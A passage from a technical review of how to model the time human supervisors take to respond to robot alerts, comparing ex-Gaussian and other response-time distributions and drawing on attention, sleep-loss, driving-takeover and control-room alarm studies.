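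The assumption also fails if the rate of checking changes. Suppose the supervisor looks up every 2 seconds on average during easy photographs and every 6 seconds during hard ones, and half the alerts arrive during each. The average wait before noticing an alert is still 4 seconds, but 1.8% of waits last longer than 20 seconds, compared with 0.7% at a constant rate. An ex-Gaussian with τ = 4 would therefore underestimate how often very slow responses occur.

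Research on driving offers some support for treating noticing as a separate delay. Janssen, Praetorius and Borst (2023), in *Predicting Human Interleaving Time in Semi-Automated Vehicles*, model a person's takeover from a partly automated vehicle as an interruption with distinct processing steps. They map response times from an earlier review of takeover studies onto those steps and estimate a distribution for each. Their initial finding is that alerts using two senses, such as sound and sight, mostly speed up the early steps and do less for the later ones.

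If this carries over to robot alerts, adding a sound should reduce τ more than μ for a supervisor who checks at random. This is an inference, and Janssen and colleagues describe their work as first steps. Their abstract gives no times for the stages.

### Other mechanisms and their tails

The gamma distribution has no normal component. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* explains that it arises when a response consists of successive steps with exponentially distributed durations, and cites its use for puzzles in which people rotate objects in their heads. A gamma distribution with the invented supervisor's mean and standard deviation corresponds to about three steps averaging 2.4 seconds each. Its hazard levels off at a higher value than the ex-Gaussian's, so its tail is shorter.

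A Weibull distribution describes the time until the first of many parallel processes finishes. A supervisor might notice a stuck robot from the message, the motionless dot on the map or the frozen camera feed, whichever they see first. With the mean and standard deviation used here, the hazard keeps rising, and very slow responses are rarer than in the other models.

The lognormal distribution arises when many random influences multiply the response time. For example, fatigue might make every step take 50% longer, and a confusing map might double that. The logarithm of the response time is then a sum of many terms, so it is roughly normal. The hazard (the rate of responding at a given moment if the supervisor hasn't yet responded) rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. Once it is falling, the expected remaining wait grows as the supervisor's silence continues.

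In the shifted Wald model, the person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. According to Matzke, its parameters are the average rate γ at which evidence accumulates, the threshold α and a shift θ, which is the time taken by everything outside the decision. The mean response time is θ + α/γ and the variance is α/γ³. A cautious supervisor has a high α, while an unclear camera image lowers γ. The hazard rises to a peak and then falls to a steady level, so the far tail is close to exponential. Matzke considers the model particularly suited to tasks with only one possible response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on.

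The drift-diffusion model adds a second threshold, so it predicts which of two responses a person chooses as well as when. That suits a supervisor who has to decide whether the robot needs help or can be left alone. The model's parameters include the rate of evidence accumulation, the time taken by other processes, the distance between the thresholds, which represents caution, and the starting point, which represents bias towards one choice. Fitting the model requires a record of both choices, so a log that contains only interventions is not enough.

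Wu, Huang and Zhang's *Human Decision-Making Behavior Modeling for Human Multi-Robot Interaction System* applies the diffusion model to a simulated supervisor of three robots. The evidence is each robot's deviation from its planned path, and the supervisor intervenes when this deviation reaches 3 metres. One robot gets stuck between two obstacles and crosses that threshold after 6.22 seconds. No person took part, so this time follows from the chosen settings. The supervisor also acts on the robot's position rather than on an alert, so the 6.22 seconds is not a response time in the sense used here.

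The next table compares some of these distributions, each with a mean of 7 seconds and a standard deviation of about 4.1 seconds. The Wald has no shift here, and the diffusion model is missing because its response times also depend on the choice.

| Model | 50th percentile | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | Hazard late in a long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 6.4 s | 14.6 s | 18.6 s | 23.4 s | Keeps rising |
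| Gamma | 6.2 s | 14.8 s | 19.8 s | 26.4 s | Rises to a steady level |
| Wald | 6.0 s | 14.9 s | 21.2 s | 30.4 s | Falls to a steady level |
| Ex-Gaussian | 5.9 s | 15.1 s | 21.5 s | 30.7 s | Steady |
| Lognormal | 6.0 s | 14.7 s | 21.3 s | 32.2 s | Falls towards zero |

The models agree to within about half a second at the 95th percentile, so the choice between them hardly matters if the robot can tolerate one missed deadline in twenty. At the 99.9th percentile they differ by almost 9 seconds. A log of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing none beyond that percentile, so it is too small to identify the right model for such slow responses.

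A mixture makes a sharper distinction between ordinary responses and very slow ones. With probability p the supervisor is attentive and the response comes from a fast distribution f₁, and otherwise it comes from a slow distribution f₂:

f(t) = p · f₁(t) + (1 − p) · f₂(t)

If the slow distribution is much slower, the hazard rises and then falls, because nearly all the alerts still open by then came during inattentive periods. Supervisor A's times show this pattern, which a single ex-Gaussian can't produce.

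*Learning alters salience and proactive attentional priority* models response times in a visual search task as a mixture of two curves, one for trials on which people look straight at the target and one for trials on which a distracting object catches their attention first. Both curves are ex-Gaussian, so the mixture and the ex-Gaussian are compatible in this study.

### Does the ex-Gaussian fit better than its rivals?

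An ex-Gaussian can resemble people's response times without being the best model of them. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the response times of people working with a decision-aid robot follow an ex-Gaussian, because earlier research found that reaction times have a similar distribution. A gamma or a lognormal might fit as well or better, but only a comparison on the same data can show whether either does.

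Before building their mixture, the visual search researchers fitted ex-Gaussian, lognormal, Weibull, chi-squared and inverse gamma curves to the trials without a distractor. The ex-Gaussian was clearly the best by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The chi-squared is a special case of the gamma, so the result is also some evidence against the gamma, though not a direct test of it.

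*The Self-Organization of a Spoken Word* gives a less favourable result for the time people take to start pronouncing a word. The researchers fitted each of 30 people separately and used simulation to judge whether a model was plausible for that person's times, which ran from 350 to 3,500 milliseconds:

| Model | People whose times it plausibly described |
|---|---|
| "Cocktail" model, a lognormal mixed with a much heavier tail | 27 of 30 |
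| Ex-Gaussian | 17 of 30 |
| Ex-Wald, the sum of a Wald and an exponential delay | 15 of 30 |

The ex-Gaussian failed for 13 people. The test didn't penalize extra parameters, so the cocktail model's flexibility may have helped it. But extra parameters weren't enough by themselves, since the ex-Wald has one more than the ex-Gaussian and still did slightly worse. If supervisors' response times resemble these, very slow responses will be more common than an ex-Gaussian predicts.

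The ranking can reverse in simulations, where the true distribution is known. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* reports simulations with response times drawn from a Wald distribution. The gamma and the lognormal were workable substitutes for the Wald when the rate of gathering evidence differed between conditions. The ex-Gaussian performed poorly when the differences in response time and the samples were large. The ex-Gaussian therefore isn't a safe default for every right-skewed distribution, though these simulations don't show that people's response times follow a Wald.

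*Using the rejection sampling for finding tests* (2025) finds that a lognormal with a shifted starting point fits one person's response times closely, and much better than the only competing model, a normal distribution. Almost any right-skewed curve would also have fit better than the normal, so this result gives little reason to prefer the shifted lognormal over other skewed models.

The ex-Gaussian and a chain of exponential stages both have a hazard that never falls, so either model can be tested without choosing rivals to compare it with. McGill and Gibbon proposed this test and found that their listener's times had such a hazard, but noted that many other distributions of response delays do not. Later researchers have repeatedly found hazards that rise to a peak and then fall in laboratory tasks, which favours the Wald or a mixture.

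This evidence doesn't show that the ex-Gaussian generally beats the gamma and the lognormal, and all of it comes from simulations or laboratory tasks with responses far quicker than a supervisor's. An engineer with a log of alerts can fit several models and compare them, but a score computed over the whole log can favor a model that fits most responses slightly better but fits the tail poorly. For long deadlines, counting the responses beyond each model's high percentiles is a better guide.

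### What a good fit leaves open

Even if the ex-Gaussian passes every check, the fit doesn't identify which step produces the exponential delay. The supervisor may look up at random, with a mean wait of 4 seconds, and then take about 3 seconds to act. Or the supervisor may notice every alert at once and then search the map for a way round the obstacle, with the same chance of finding one each second. If that search averages 4 seconds and the other steps again take about 3, the response times follow the same distribution, because the order of the two delays doesn't affect their sum.

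A louder alert would help a supervisor who hasn't looked up, but not one who is already studying the map and needs a clearer map or a suggested route. To tell these cases apart, an engineer could record when the supervisor first looks at the message, or change one step and see which part of the distribution moves. McGill and Gibbon suggested the second kind of experiment, with the same person answering the same tone sometimes with a finger and sometimes with a foot. If the tail comes from the movement, removing the tail from both sets of times should leave matching distributions.

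Pooling response times across supervisors can also create a tail that no individual's times have. Suppose five supervisors each have normally distributed response times, so τ = 0 for each, with a standard deviation of 1 second and means of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. If an engineer combines equal numbers of their responses, the pooled times have a mean of 7 seconds, a standard deviation of 3 seconds and a skewness of 0.67. Fitting an ex-Gaussian to them by matching moments gives μ = 4.9, σ = 2.2 and τ = 2.1 seconds.

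The 99th percentile of the fitted pooled curve is 15.6 seconds, but the true value is 6.3 seconds for the fastest supervisor and 14.3 seconds for the slowest. A robot that relied on the pooled curve would therefore ask the fastest supervisor for help about 9 seconds earlier than necessary. An engineer who took τ as a sign of wandering attention would also look for lapses in five supervisors who have none.

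Averaging percentiles across people, as Blinch and Cousineau do, avoids much, but not all, of this distortion. Voormann and Miller (2024), in *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions*, caution that a group curve built this way may not keep the mathematical shape of the individual curves. A group curve that looks ex-Gaussian is therefore weak evidence that each supervisor's response times follow an ex-Gaussian distribution.

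Even one person's log contains responses made under different conditions. Voormann and Miller studied four kinds of laboratory task and describe a common finding that people respond faster on average when something repeats from one trial to the next, such as the required response or the task itself. A supervisor who has just freed one robot from a narrow passage may likewise respond faster to another such request than they would after a long series of photographs. If the log doesn't record what came before each alert or how hard the event was, the variation caused by these differences becomes part of σ and τ.

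## What do the Gaussian and exponential parameters say about attention?

Many psychologists treat the parameters of an ex-Gaussian fit as measures of attention, but the evidence comes from laboratory tasks rather than from supervisors. They take μ and σ, from the Gaussian (normal) part, as a person's usual response speed and its ordinary variation, and τ, from the exponential part, as a sign of how often attention lapses and for how long. Even in the laboratory, though, τ can rise without a lapse in attention, so an engineer who relied on this interpretation could mistakenly call a supervisor with a large τ inattentive and recommend more breaks.

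### People with attention problems

In 2000, Leth-Steensen and colleagues found that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had a larger τ than other children, and suggested that lapses of attention were the reason. *Differences in Ex-Gaussian Parameters from Response Time Distributions Between Individuals* (Bella-Fernández, Martin-Moratinos and colleagues, 2023) pooled 51 studies comparing people with and without ADHD. The study measured each difference by Cohen's d, the gap between group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive d means a higher value in people with ADHD.

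| Measure | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| σ | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| τ | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.66 |
| Mean response time | 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Standard deviation of response times | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.72 |

The ex-Gaussian fits suggest that people with ADHD typically respond about as fast as other people and that the difference is mostly in the slow tail, whereas the mean alone suggests that they are slower in general. Small studies tended to report higher values of μ for people with ADHD. Correcting for this gives a d of −0.17, which would make their typical responses slightly faster.

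The ordinary standard deviation separates groups with and without ADHD at least as well as τ does, but neither is a good guide to whether an individual has ADHD. If τ were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen person with ADHD would have a larger τ than a randomly chosen person without it only about 65% of the time.

Bella-Fernández and colleagues list three explanations for the larger τ: lapses of attention, poor regulation of mental effort, and slower accumulation of the evidence needed for a decision. Lapses should occur in any kind of task, and the difference in τ appeared in all six kinds they examined, with d between 0.37 and 0.62. It was largest in tests of sustained attention. However, the difference was not larger in samples with a higher share of people whose ADHD was mainly inattentive. It tended to be smaller in those samples, though this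 trend could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Dementia offers another test. Schumacher, Cromarty and colleagues (2019), in *Structural correlates of attention dysfunction in Lewy body dementia and Alzheimer's disease*, expected τ to be especially large in Lewy body dementia, because fluctuating attention is one of its core symptoms. Participants saw four arrows and indicated which way most of them pointed. The average parameters, in milliseconds, were:

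| Group | People | μ | σ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, same age | 22 | 649 | 60 | 313 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 28 | 749 | 79 | 523 |
| Lewy body dementia | 39 | 931 | 125 | 573 |

People with Alzheimer's disease differed significantly from healthy people only in τ, while those with Lewy body dementia differed in all three parameters. The predicted difference in τ between the two diseases did not appear. Among people with Lewy body dementia, a clinical score of fluctuating attention had a correlation of 0.32 with τ and 0.31 with μ, and neither was significant. With a sample of 39, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but these results give no reason to think τ tracks fluctuating attention better than μ does. The researchers fitted easy and hard trials together, so differences between trials may have added to τ.

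### Experiments that change one parameter

Changing one feature of a task to see which parameter changes is a clearer test than comparing groups of people, who differ in many ways. Moret-Tatay, Leth-Steensen and colleagues did this in *The Effect of Corrective Feedback on Performance in Basic Cognitive Tasks* (2016), using messages that told participants after each response whether it was correct. Forty students did the Stroop colour task, and another thirty judged whether a word matched its colour. Everyone completed one block with the messages and one without.

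Average response times were about 18 milliseconds shorter with feedback in the first task and 37 milliseconds shorter in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. τ fell significantly in both tasks, by about 19 milliseconds in the first and 48 in the second, as inferred from the published test statistics. Feedback had no significant effect on μ, σ or accuracy.

Moret-Tatay and colleagues propose that feedback reduced either lapses or the habit of double-checking before responding. They consider a general drop in caution less likely because it should have lowered μ as well. Each fit used at most 40 responses, far fewer than the usual minimum of 100, so the individual estimates are noisy. Averaging over 30 or 40 people reduces this noise.

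The difference between these explanations matters when giving feedback to a robot's supervisor. A supervisor who sometimes checks the map twice before placing a waypoint is being careful, and feedback that discouraged the second check could shorten τ but make the interventions worse.

The same manipulation doesn't always move the same parameter. In the Stroop task used by Moret-Tatay and colleagues, whether the word matched its colour changed τ but had no significant effect on μ. Matzke and Wagenmakers reviewed 54 applications of the ex-Gaussian and found that μ changed in all eight Stroop comparisons and τ in six. Some of their other counts are more consistent:

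| What the experimenters varied | Comparisons | μ changed | σ changed | τ changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting items beside the target | 14 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Time between a cue and the target | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of times an item was shown | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Order in which people recalled items | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Clear or degraded image | 9 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Common or rare words | 18 | 16 | 7 | 12 |

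The counts are rough because the original studies used different criteria for deciding that a parameter had changed, from strict significance tests to looking at a graph. They still show that τ can change in memory experiments, where lapses are not the obvious explanation. They also show that distracting items, which make selective attention harder, mostly affect μ. One research group in the review even attributed μ to attention and τ to intention.

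A slower pace may also affect μ. *Application of the ex-Gaussian function* gives values from a Stroop experiment with and without a hypnotic suggestion intended to stop the words from interfering. When the next word came 3.5 seconds after a response instead of half a second, μ was 37 to 80 milliseconds higher in all six combinations of word type and suggestion. If the effect carries over to supervisors, who may wait many minutes between alerts, idle time could slow their typical responses as well as their slowest ones.

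### Sleep loss and long periods of monitoring

The laboratory task closest to waiting for an alert is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people watch for a signal and press a button as soon as it appears. *The restoration ability of a short nap after sleep deprivation* reports average results for 38 people, who also did the task after a nap of about 26 minutes:

| Response time | Before sleep deprivation | After sleep deprivation | After the nap |
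|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 280 ms | 299 ms | 289 ms |
| Median | 336 ms | 368 ms | 357 ms |
| Mean | 353 ms | 472 ms | 409 ms |
| Slowest | 473 ms | 948 ms | 681 ms |

Sleep deprivation raised the median by 32 milliseconds and doubled the slowest time. The nap reversed about half of the increase in the mean. *Alteration of Brain Gray Matter Density After 24 h of Sleep Deprivation* describes a similar pattern. Its speed scores, converted to times, show the fastest tenth of responses slowing from about 270 to 290 milliseconds and the slowest tenth from about 460 to 890. Neither study fitted an ex-Gaussian, but if they had, most of the change would probably appear in τ and a little in μ.

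Response times also depend on the time of night. In *Sensitivity and Validity of Psychometric Tests for Assessing Driving Impairment*, people who stayed up all night averaged 265 milliseconds at 1 a.m., close to their 258 after a normal night. By 5 a.m. they averaged 308, and the average number of lapses had risen from about one to six. A robot that relies on a supervisor's daytime response times might therefore request help too late before dawn, though nobody has measured how much extra time it should allow.

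These studies can't confirm that τ measures lapses of attention, because they identify lapses by response time. *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation*, for example, counts any response slower than 500 milliseconds as a lapse, so a higher lapse count only means that more responses were slow. Showing that attention lapsed requires other evidence, such as where the person was looking.

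Long monitoring can impair performance even without sleep loss. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets as their watch went on, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to earlier research summarised in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

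Researchers still dispute the cause after more than 75 years, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research*. People may become worse at perceiving signals, or, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses, they may demand stronger evidence before they respond. A supervisor who has seen many robots free themselves might likewise become slower to intervene while watching just as closely.

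Vigilance researchers often count missed signals, but a robot's alert is harder to miss if it stays on the screen until someone answers. A loss of attention that would otherwise cause a miss could then cause a very slow response, which would lengthen the tail of the response-time distribution. This is plausible but needs to be tested with data from supervisors.

### A longer tail without lapses

In 2009, Matzke and Wagenmakers used the two-threshold drift-diffusion model to raise the most direct objection to the common reading. The diffusion model's parameters have well-tested psychological meanings, so if μ, σ and τ also measured distinct mental processes, each should change with a different diffusion parameter.

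They took realistic parameter ranges from 23 earlier applications of the model. They then varied one parameter at a time in 1,000 steps, holding the others at their average values. At each step they generated 10,000 response times and fitted an ex-Gaussian to the correct responses. The main results were:

| Change in the diffusion model | μ | σ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulates faster | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Much lower |
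| More caution (thresholds further apart) | Much higher | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| Stronger bias towards the response given | Much lower | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| More time spent outside the decision | Much higher | No change | No change |

The simulated process has no lapses, yet τ rises when evidence accumulates more slowly or the person becomes more cautious. A rise in both μ and τ is also ambiguous, because it could result from more caution or from slower evidence accumulation together with a longer movement time.

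Matzke reports that Schmiedek and colleagues found that τ correlated strongly with working memory and reasoning. In simulations, they could explain this entirely by differences in how fast people gather evidence. By analogy, a supervisor with a large τ might be attentive but find the camera images hard to interpret.

Switching to the shifted Wald distribution doesn't solve the problem. When Matzke and Wagenmakers increased caution in the diffusion model, the Wald's caution parameter, α, went down.

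These simulations concern quick choices between two responses. A supervisor's response also includes steps that the diffusion model doesn't separate, such as noticing the alert. Any of these steps could also cause a large τ, so the objection is probably stronger for supervisors than for people in the laboratory.

### What the parameters are still useful for

The objection doesn't affect the use of μ, σ and τ to describe response times. To predict when a supervisor will answer, a robot needs the right distribution, whatever produces it. Suppose a new alert sound reduces τ from 4 seconds to 2, while μ stays at 3 and σ at 0.8. The 99th percentile falls from 21.5 seconds to 12.4, so the robot can send its requests about 9 seconds later with the same risk of a late answer. This is true whether the sound prevented lapses or interrupted other work.

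Researchers can also use the ex-Gaussian alongside a model of mental processes. Voormann and Miller fitted ex-Gaussian and diffusion models to data from the same four kinds of laboratory task. They used the ex-Gaussian to describe how the response time distributions changed and the diffusion model to suggest why.

Comparisons between supervisors are safest when the task stays the same. If one supervisor handles open tunnels and another cluttered ones, their values of τ differ for reasons unrelated to the people. Even within one task, an engineer shouldn't interpret each parameter separately. Rahman points out that a fit can give a larger τ and a smaller μ for nearly the same curve. When the parameters change, the engineer should check whether the predicted percentiles changed too.

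### Two supervisors with the same average

The laboratory values are much smaller than those an engineer might find in a log of robot alerts. In the studies that Bella-Fernández and colleagues reviewed, τ ranged from 30 to 400 milliseconds, so the invented supervisor's τ of 4 seconds is ten times the top of that range. Laboratory tasks limit how long a response can take. In the feedback experiments, the word disappeared after 2.5 seconds, so a ten-second lapse couldn't have appeared among the response times. A large τ in a log could come from longer lapses, but also from a second task, a badly placed message or a decision to wait.

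The invented supervisor (C) and a second invented one (D) both have an average response time of 7 seconds and σ = 0.8, but C has μ = 3 and τ = 4, while D has μ = 6 and τ = 1.

| Time allowed | C answers in time | D answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 38% | 3% |
| 8 s | 71% | 82% |
| 12 s | 89% | 99.7% |

C is the better choice when the robot needs help within 5 seconds, and D when it can wait for 12. They also benefit from different improvements. Suppose the robot can wait 8 seconds, and the engineer can either halve τ, perhaps with a sound that gets the supervisor's attention, or halve μ, perhaps with a clearer map and a suggested route:

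| Change | C misses | D misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 18% |
| Halve τ | 9% | 6% |
| Halve μ | 20% | 1% |

C gains more from the shorter tail and D from the faster typical response. These figures follow from the formula and the assumed effects of each change. The parameters show which part of the distribution to improve, but not whether a sound would halve τ.

### Telling a lapse from a busy moment

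To find out why C is sometimes slow, the engineer needs records from the time between the alert and the response. Eye tracking shows where the supervisor was looking, and the photograph-checking software shows whether they kept working. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues recorded eye movements during vigilance tasks (*Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, 2018), so the method is practical in the laboratory. The patterns in the next table are reasonable guesses that still need testing on supervisors.

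| Reason for the delay | Where the supervisor looks | What the logs show | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy with photographs | From one photograph to the next | Labelling continues at the usual pace | Pause the photographs during an alert |
| Lapse of attention | Away from the work, or at one spot | Labelling stops and nothing else begins | More breaks or shorter shifts |
| Message hard to see | At the robot's display but not at the message | Another window may cover the message | Move or enlarge the message |
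| Difficult situation | Between the map and the camera views | The supervisor zooms or moves the map | Suggest a route |
| Waiting on purpose | Back at the robot several times | The robot is still trying to free itself | Let the supervisor mark the alert as seen |

Neither record is enough alone, because people can look at a message without taking it in, and labelling also stops when a supervisor is thinking about a hard photograph. A short question after some of the slowest responses could help, although people may not remember or admit that their minds had wandered.

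The engineer could get stronger evidence by removing the photographs during randomly chosen periods and comparing response times with and without them. If τ nearly disappears without the photographs, the second task is the likely cause. If τ stays large, and grows during long or late shifts, lapses become a more likely explanation.

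## How long do operators of automated systems take to respond?

Published response times for operators of automated systems range from under a second to a minute and a half, largely because researchers time different things. Accepting an alarm takes a few seconds, while finding its cause and correcting it can take a minute or more. The closest direct application of the ex-Gaussian is to the time people take to answer a robot's advice, not its requests for help. Most other measurements come from cars and control rooms, so an engineer has to extrapolate from them to robot supervisors.

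### Answering a robot's advice

Akash and colleagues asked people to work with a robot to search simulated buildings for gunmen. The robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. Half the buildings held gunmen. Participants didn't know that the robot's advice was right 70% of the time. Each person completed three missions of 15 buildings and tried to finish them as fast as possible.

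The robot showed a different amount of information in each mission. At the lowest level, it gave only its finding and its recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected, and the highest level added seven thermal images from inside the building.

This extra information could be worth the time it took to read. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice therefore took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while heavy armour always took 7. Someone who saw only the recommendation would have done better to ignore it, but studying the images might have revealed the buildings where light armour was safe.

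The researchers recruited 221 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 25 who took longer than 40.45 seconds over any response, suspecting that these people weren't paying attention. That left 196 people and 8,820 decisions. In the model, a person making a decision is in a state of either low or high workload, and each state has its own ex-Gaussian distribution of response times. In the table, μ, σ and τ are the published estimates, and the other columns follow from them.

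| State | μ | σ | τ | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 0.27 s | 0.30 s | 0.43 s | 0.7 s | 1.7 s | 2.4 s |
| High workload | 0.72 s | 0.27 s | 2.25 s | 3.0 s | 7.5 s | 11.1 s |

The low- and high-workload curves differ mainly in the tail. τ is about five times as large under high workload, while μ rises by less than half a second and σ barely changes. About 5% of the probability under the low-workload curve falls before the recommendation appears.

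The density printed in the paper's appendix leaves out a division by σ√2 inside the erfc function. The mistake probably didn't affect the fit, because with the correct formula the two curves cross at 1.19 seconds, where Akash and colleagues report that high workload becomes the more likely state.

Excluding the slowest people matters more. The cut-off of 40.45 seconds was the 99.5th percentile of all the original responses, so about one response in 200 was slower. Under the fitted high-workload curve, only about one in 46 million would be. Some of the excluded participants had probably left their screens. Supervisors can do that too, and a robot using these parameters would not account for it.

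### Using response times to choose what to show

Akash and colleagues wanted the robot to adjust how much information it gave according to the person's state. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which hidden states change from one step to the next, partly because of what the machine does, and can only be inferred from indirect signs. The hidden states are trust and workload, each either low or high. Trust is inferred from whether the person follows the robot's advice. People in the high-trust state followed it about 98% of the time, and those in the low-trust state almost never did. Workload is inferred from response time.

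If p is the robot's current estimate of the probability of high workload, a response after t seconds changes it to

P(high | t) = p · f_high(t) / (p · f_high(t) + (1 − p) · f_low(t))

where f_high and f_low are the two ex-Gaussian densities. The fitted probability at the start of a mission is 0.69. Starting from there, an answer after 0.6 seconds lowers the estimate to about 0.25, and an answer after 4 seconds raises it above 0.99. Before the next building, the robot also allows for a change of state. The chance of a change depends on its new recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and how much information it shows.

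The controller then picks the level of information with the best expected score over the coming decisions. A weight ζ between 0 and 1 sets how much the score depends on the quality of decisions, and the remaining weight, 1 − ζ, goes to their speed. The speed part uses only the mean of each ex-Gaussian, μ + τ. That suits a game in which every second of delay matters equally, but it would not suit a stuck robot with a deadline, for which one 20-second response may be far worse than four 5-second responses.

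The researchers tested three versions on new groups of 100 and 97 people, after exclusions. With ζ = 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images because they took too long to read. With ζ = 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the person's trust was very probably high, to keep people from following bad advice. All three versions fell between constantly high and constantly low information in both decision quality and speed. The version with ζ = 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than constant medium information. The controller therefore lets an engineer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but does not improve both.

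The experiment did not measure workload independently of response time. The "high-workload" state is the one with slower responses, and a person in it might be overloaded, cautious or carefully comparing seven images. The model also uses the same parameters for everyone, so it can classify a habitually slow person as overloaded. Akash and colleagues note that the model simplifies by treating trust and workload separately, although the two may affect each other.

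The task is the main limitation in applying these results to requests for intervention. Participants were already working through the buildings when each recommendation arrived, and they had no other task to interrupt. The building also didn't become more dangerous while they thought. Their response times leave out much of what slows a supervisor, such as noticing an alert and breaking off another task, so a robot shouldn't use the fitted values to decide how early to ask for help.

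*Characterization of the operator cognitive state using response times* (2012) also infers a mental quantity from response times. Its data come from a US Air Force simulation in which people handled several tasks of varying difficulty while directing airborne search munitions at ground targets. The method converts each response time to a level of task difficulty on a continuous scale, and longer times always give higher levels. An operator who looked away during an easy task would therefore seem to be doing a hard one. The method estimates how demanding the work was, but a robot that needs help has to predict when the operator will next respond.

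### Cars and control rooms

The largest collection of measured response times comes from studies of partly automated cars. These studies usually measure the time from the car's request that the driver take over, or from the appearance of the hazard if the car makes no request, until the driver resumes control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. In experiments with longer averages, the times also varied more from person to person.

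Unlike remote supervisors, drivers sit at the controls, can see the road, and are in danger themselves. The supervisor of the tunnel robot has to find the right robot on a screen and work out from a map and camera views why it has stopped. Supervisors therefore probably take longer than 2.7 seconds on average, but how much longer is unknown.

In control-room studies, response times can be measured from before the alarm starts. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. For the first two faults, all times were measured from the start of the fault. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a tank failed. "Reaction time" ended when the person switched a nitrogen valve to manual, "response time" when they made their last adjustment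 to that valve, and "recovery time" when the low-pressure alarm cleared.

These times include the interval before the operator could have known about the fault. One group had an artificial intelligence (AI) system that detected faults early and suggested steps to correct them. In the first two faults, this group had shorter reaction and recovery times than a group with the same displays but no AI support. Part of this difference may be due to the earlier warning. If a fault takes 30 seconds to set off an alarm and the operator acts 10 seconds later, the recorded time is 40 seconds. Warning the operator 20 seconds sooner would reduce the recorded time to 20 seconds, even if the operator still took 10 seconds to act.

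For the third fault, which threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms, the "response time" ended with the operator's last action before the temperature shot up. A longer time was therefore better, because it meant the operator had held off the failure for longer. Averaging these times with the response times for the other two faults would make no sense.

Speed was also a poor predictor of success in this experiment. When Amazu and colleagues used the logs to predict which operators would fail, reaction time did not help, and response time helped much less than the number of alarms or the type of fault. Operators who switched quickly to manual control did not necessarily choose the right setting afterwards.

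### The signaller at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal and collided with a high-speed train near Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people. A signaller in a control room at Slough had taken about 18 seconds to respond to an alarm. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised the delay. Stanton and Baber (2008) asked whether anyone could reasonably have responded faster in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*.

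The signaller's workstation logged the first alarm at 08:08:29, when the commuter train entered the section of track beyond the red signal. It logged a second at 08:08:36, when the train entered the next section, and a third at 08:08:49, one second before the collision. The signaller responded about 3 seconds before the trains met, which was about 18 seconds after the first alarm and 11 seconds after the second.

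Both starting points are defensible. The signaller told the inquiry that he watched the screen and expected the train to stop, because in every earlier incident he had handled, the train had stopped within the safety margin beyond the signal. Stanton and Baber think he probably changed his mind when the second alarm showed that the train was still moving. If so, he spent part of the 18 seconds deliberately waiting, much as a supervisor does when giving a robot time to free itself.

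To judge the total, Stanton and Baber first collected 13 studies of responses to alarms in aviation, nuclear power and process control. They split the times into stages and took the shortest and longest values for each:

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the alarm | 1 s | 2 s |
| Accepting it, usually with a key press | 1 s | 7 s |
| Analysing what it means | 2 s | 6 s |
| Investigating the cause | 6 s | 30 s |
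| Correcting the problem | 7 s | 45 s |
| Total | 17 s | 90 s |

Observing and accepting an alarm make up only 10 to 12% of the total, so a log of first clicks would leave out most of the response time. The totals are rough because they add up stages from different tasks and different people. Only six of the studies timed responses all the way to a correction. One reported an average of 17.1 seconds, below the signaller's 18, and most reported averages between 20 and 60 seconds.

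The second method, critical path analysis, models the signaller's actions. It breaks the response into small steps with standard durations and assigns each to a channel, such as vision, hearing, thinking or hand movement. Steps that use the same channel have to follow one another, while steps in different channels can overlap if neither depends on the other. The total response time is the duration of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. For example, searching a screen for new information takes 2.3 seconds in the model, and moving a hand to a button and pressing it takes 0.5 seconds. If the signaller can do both at once, the button press adds no time.

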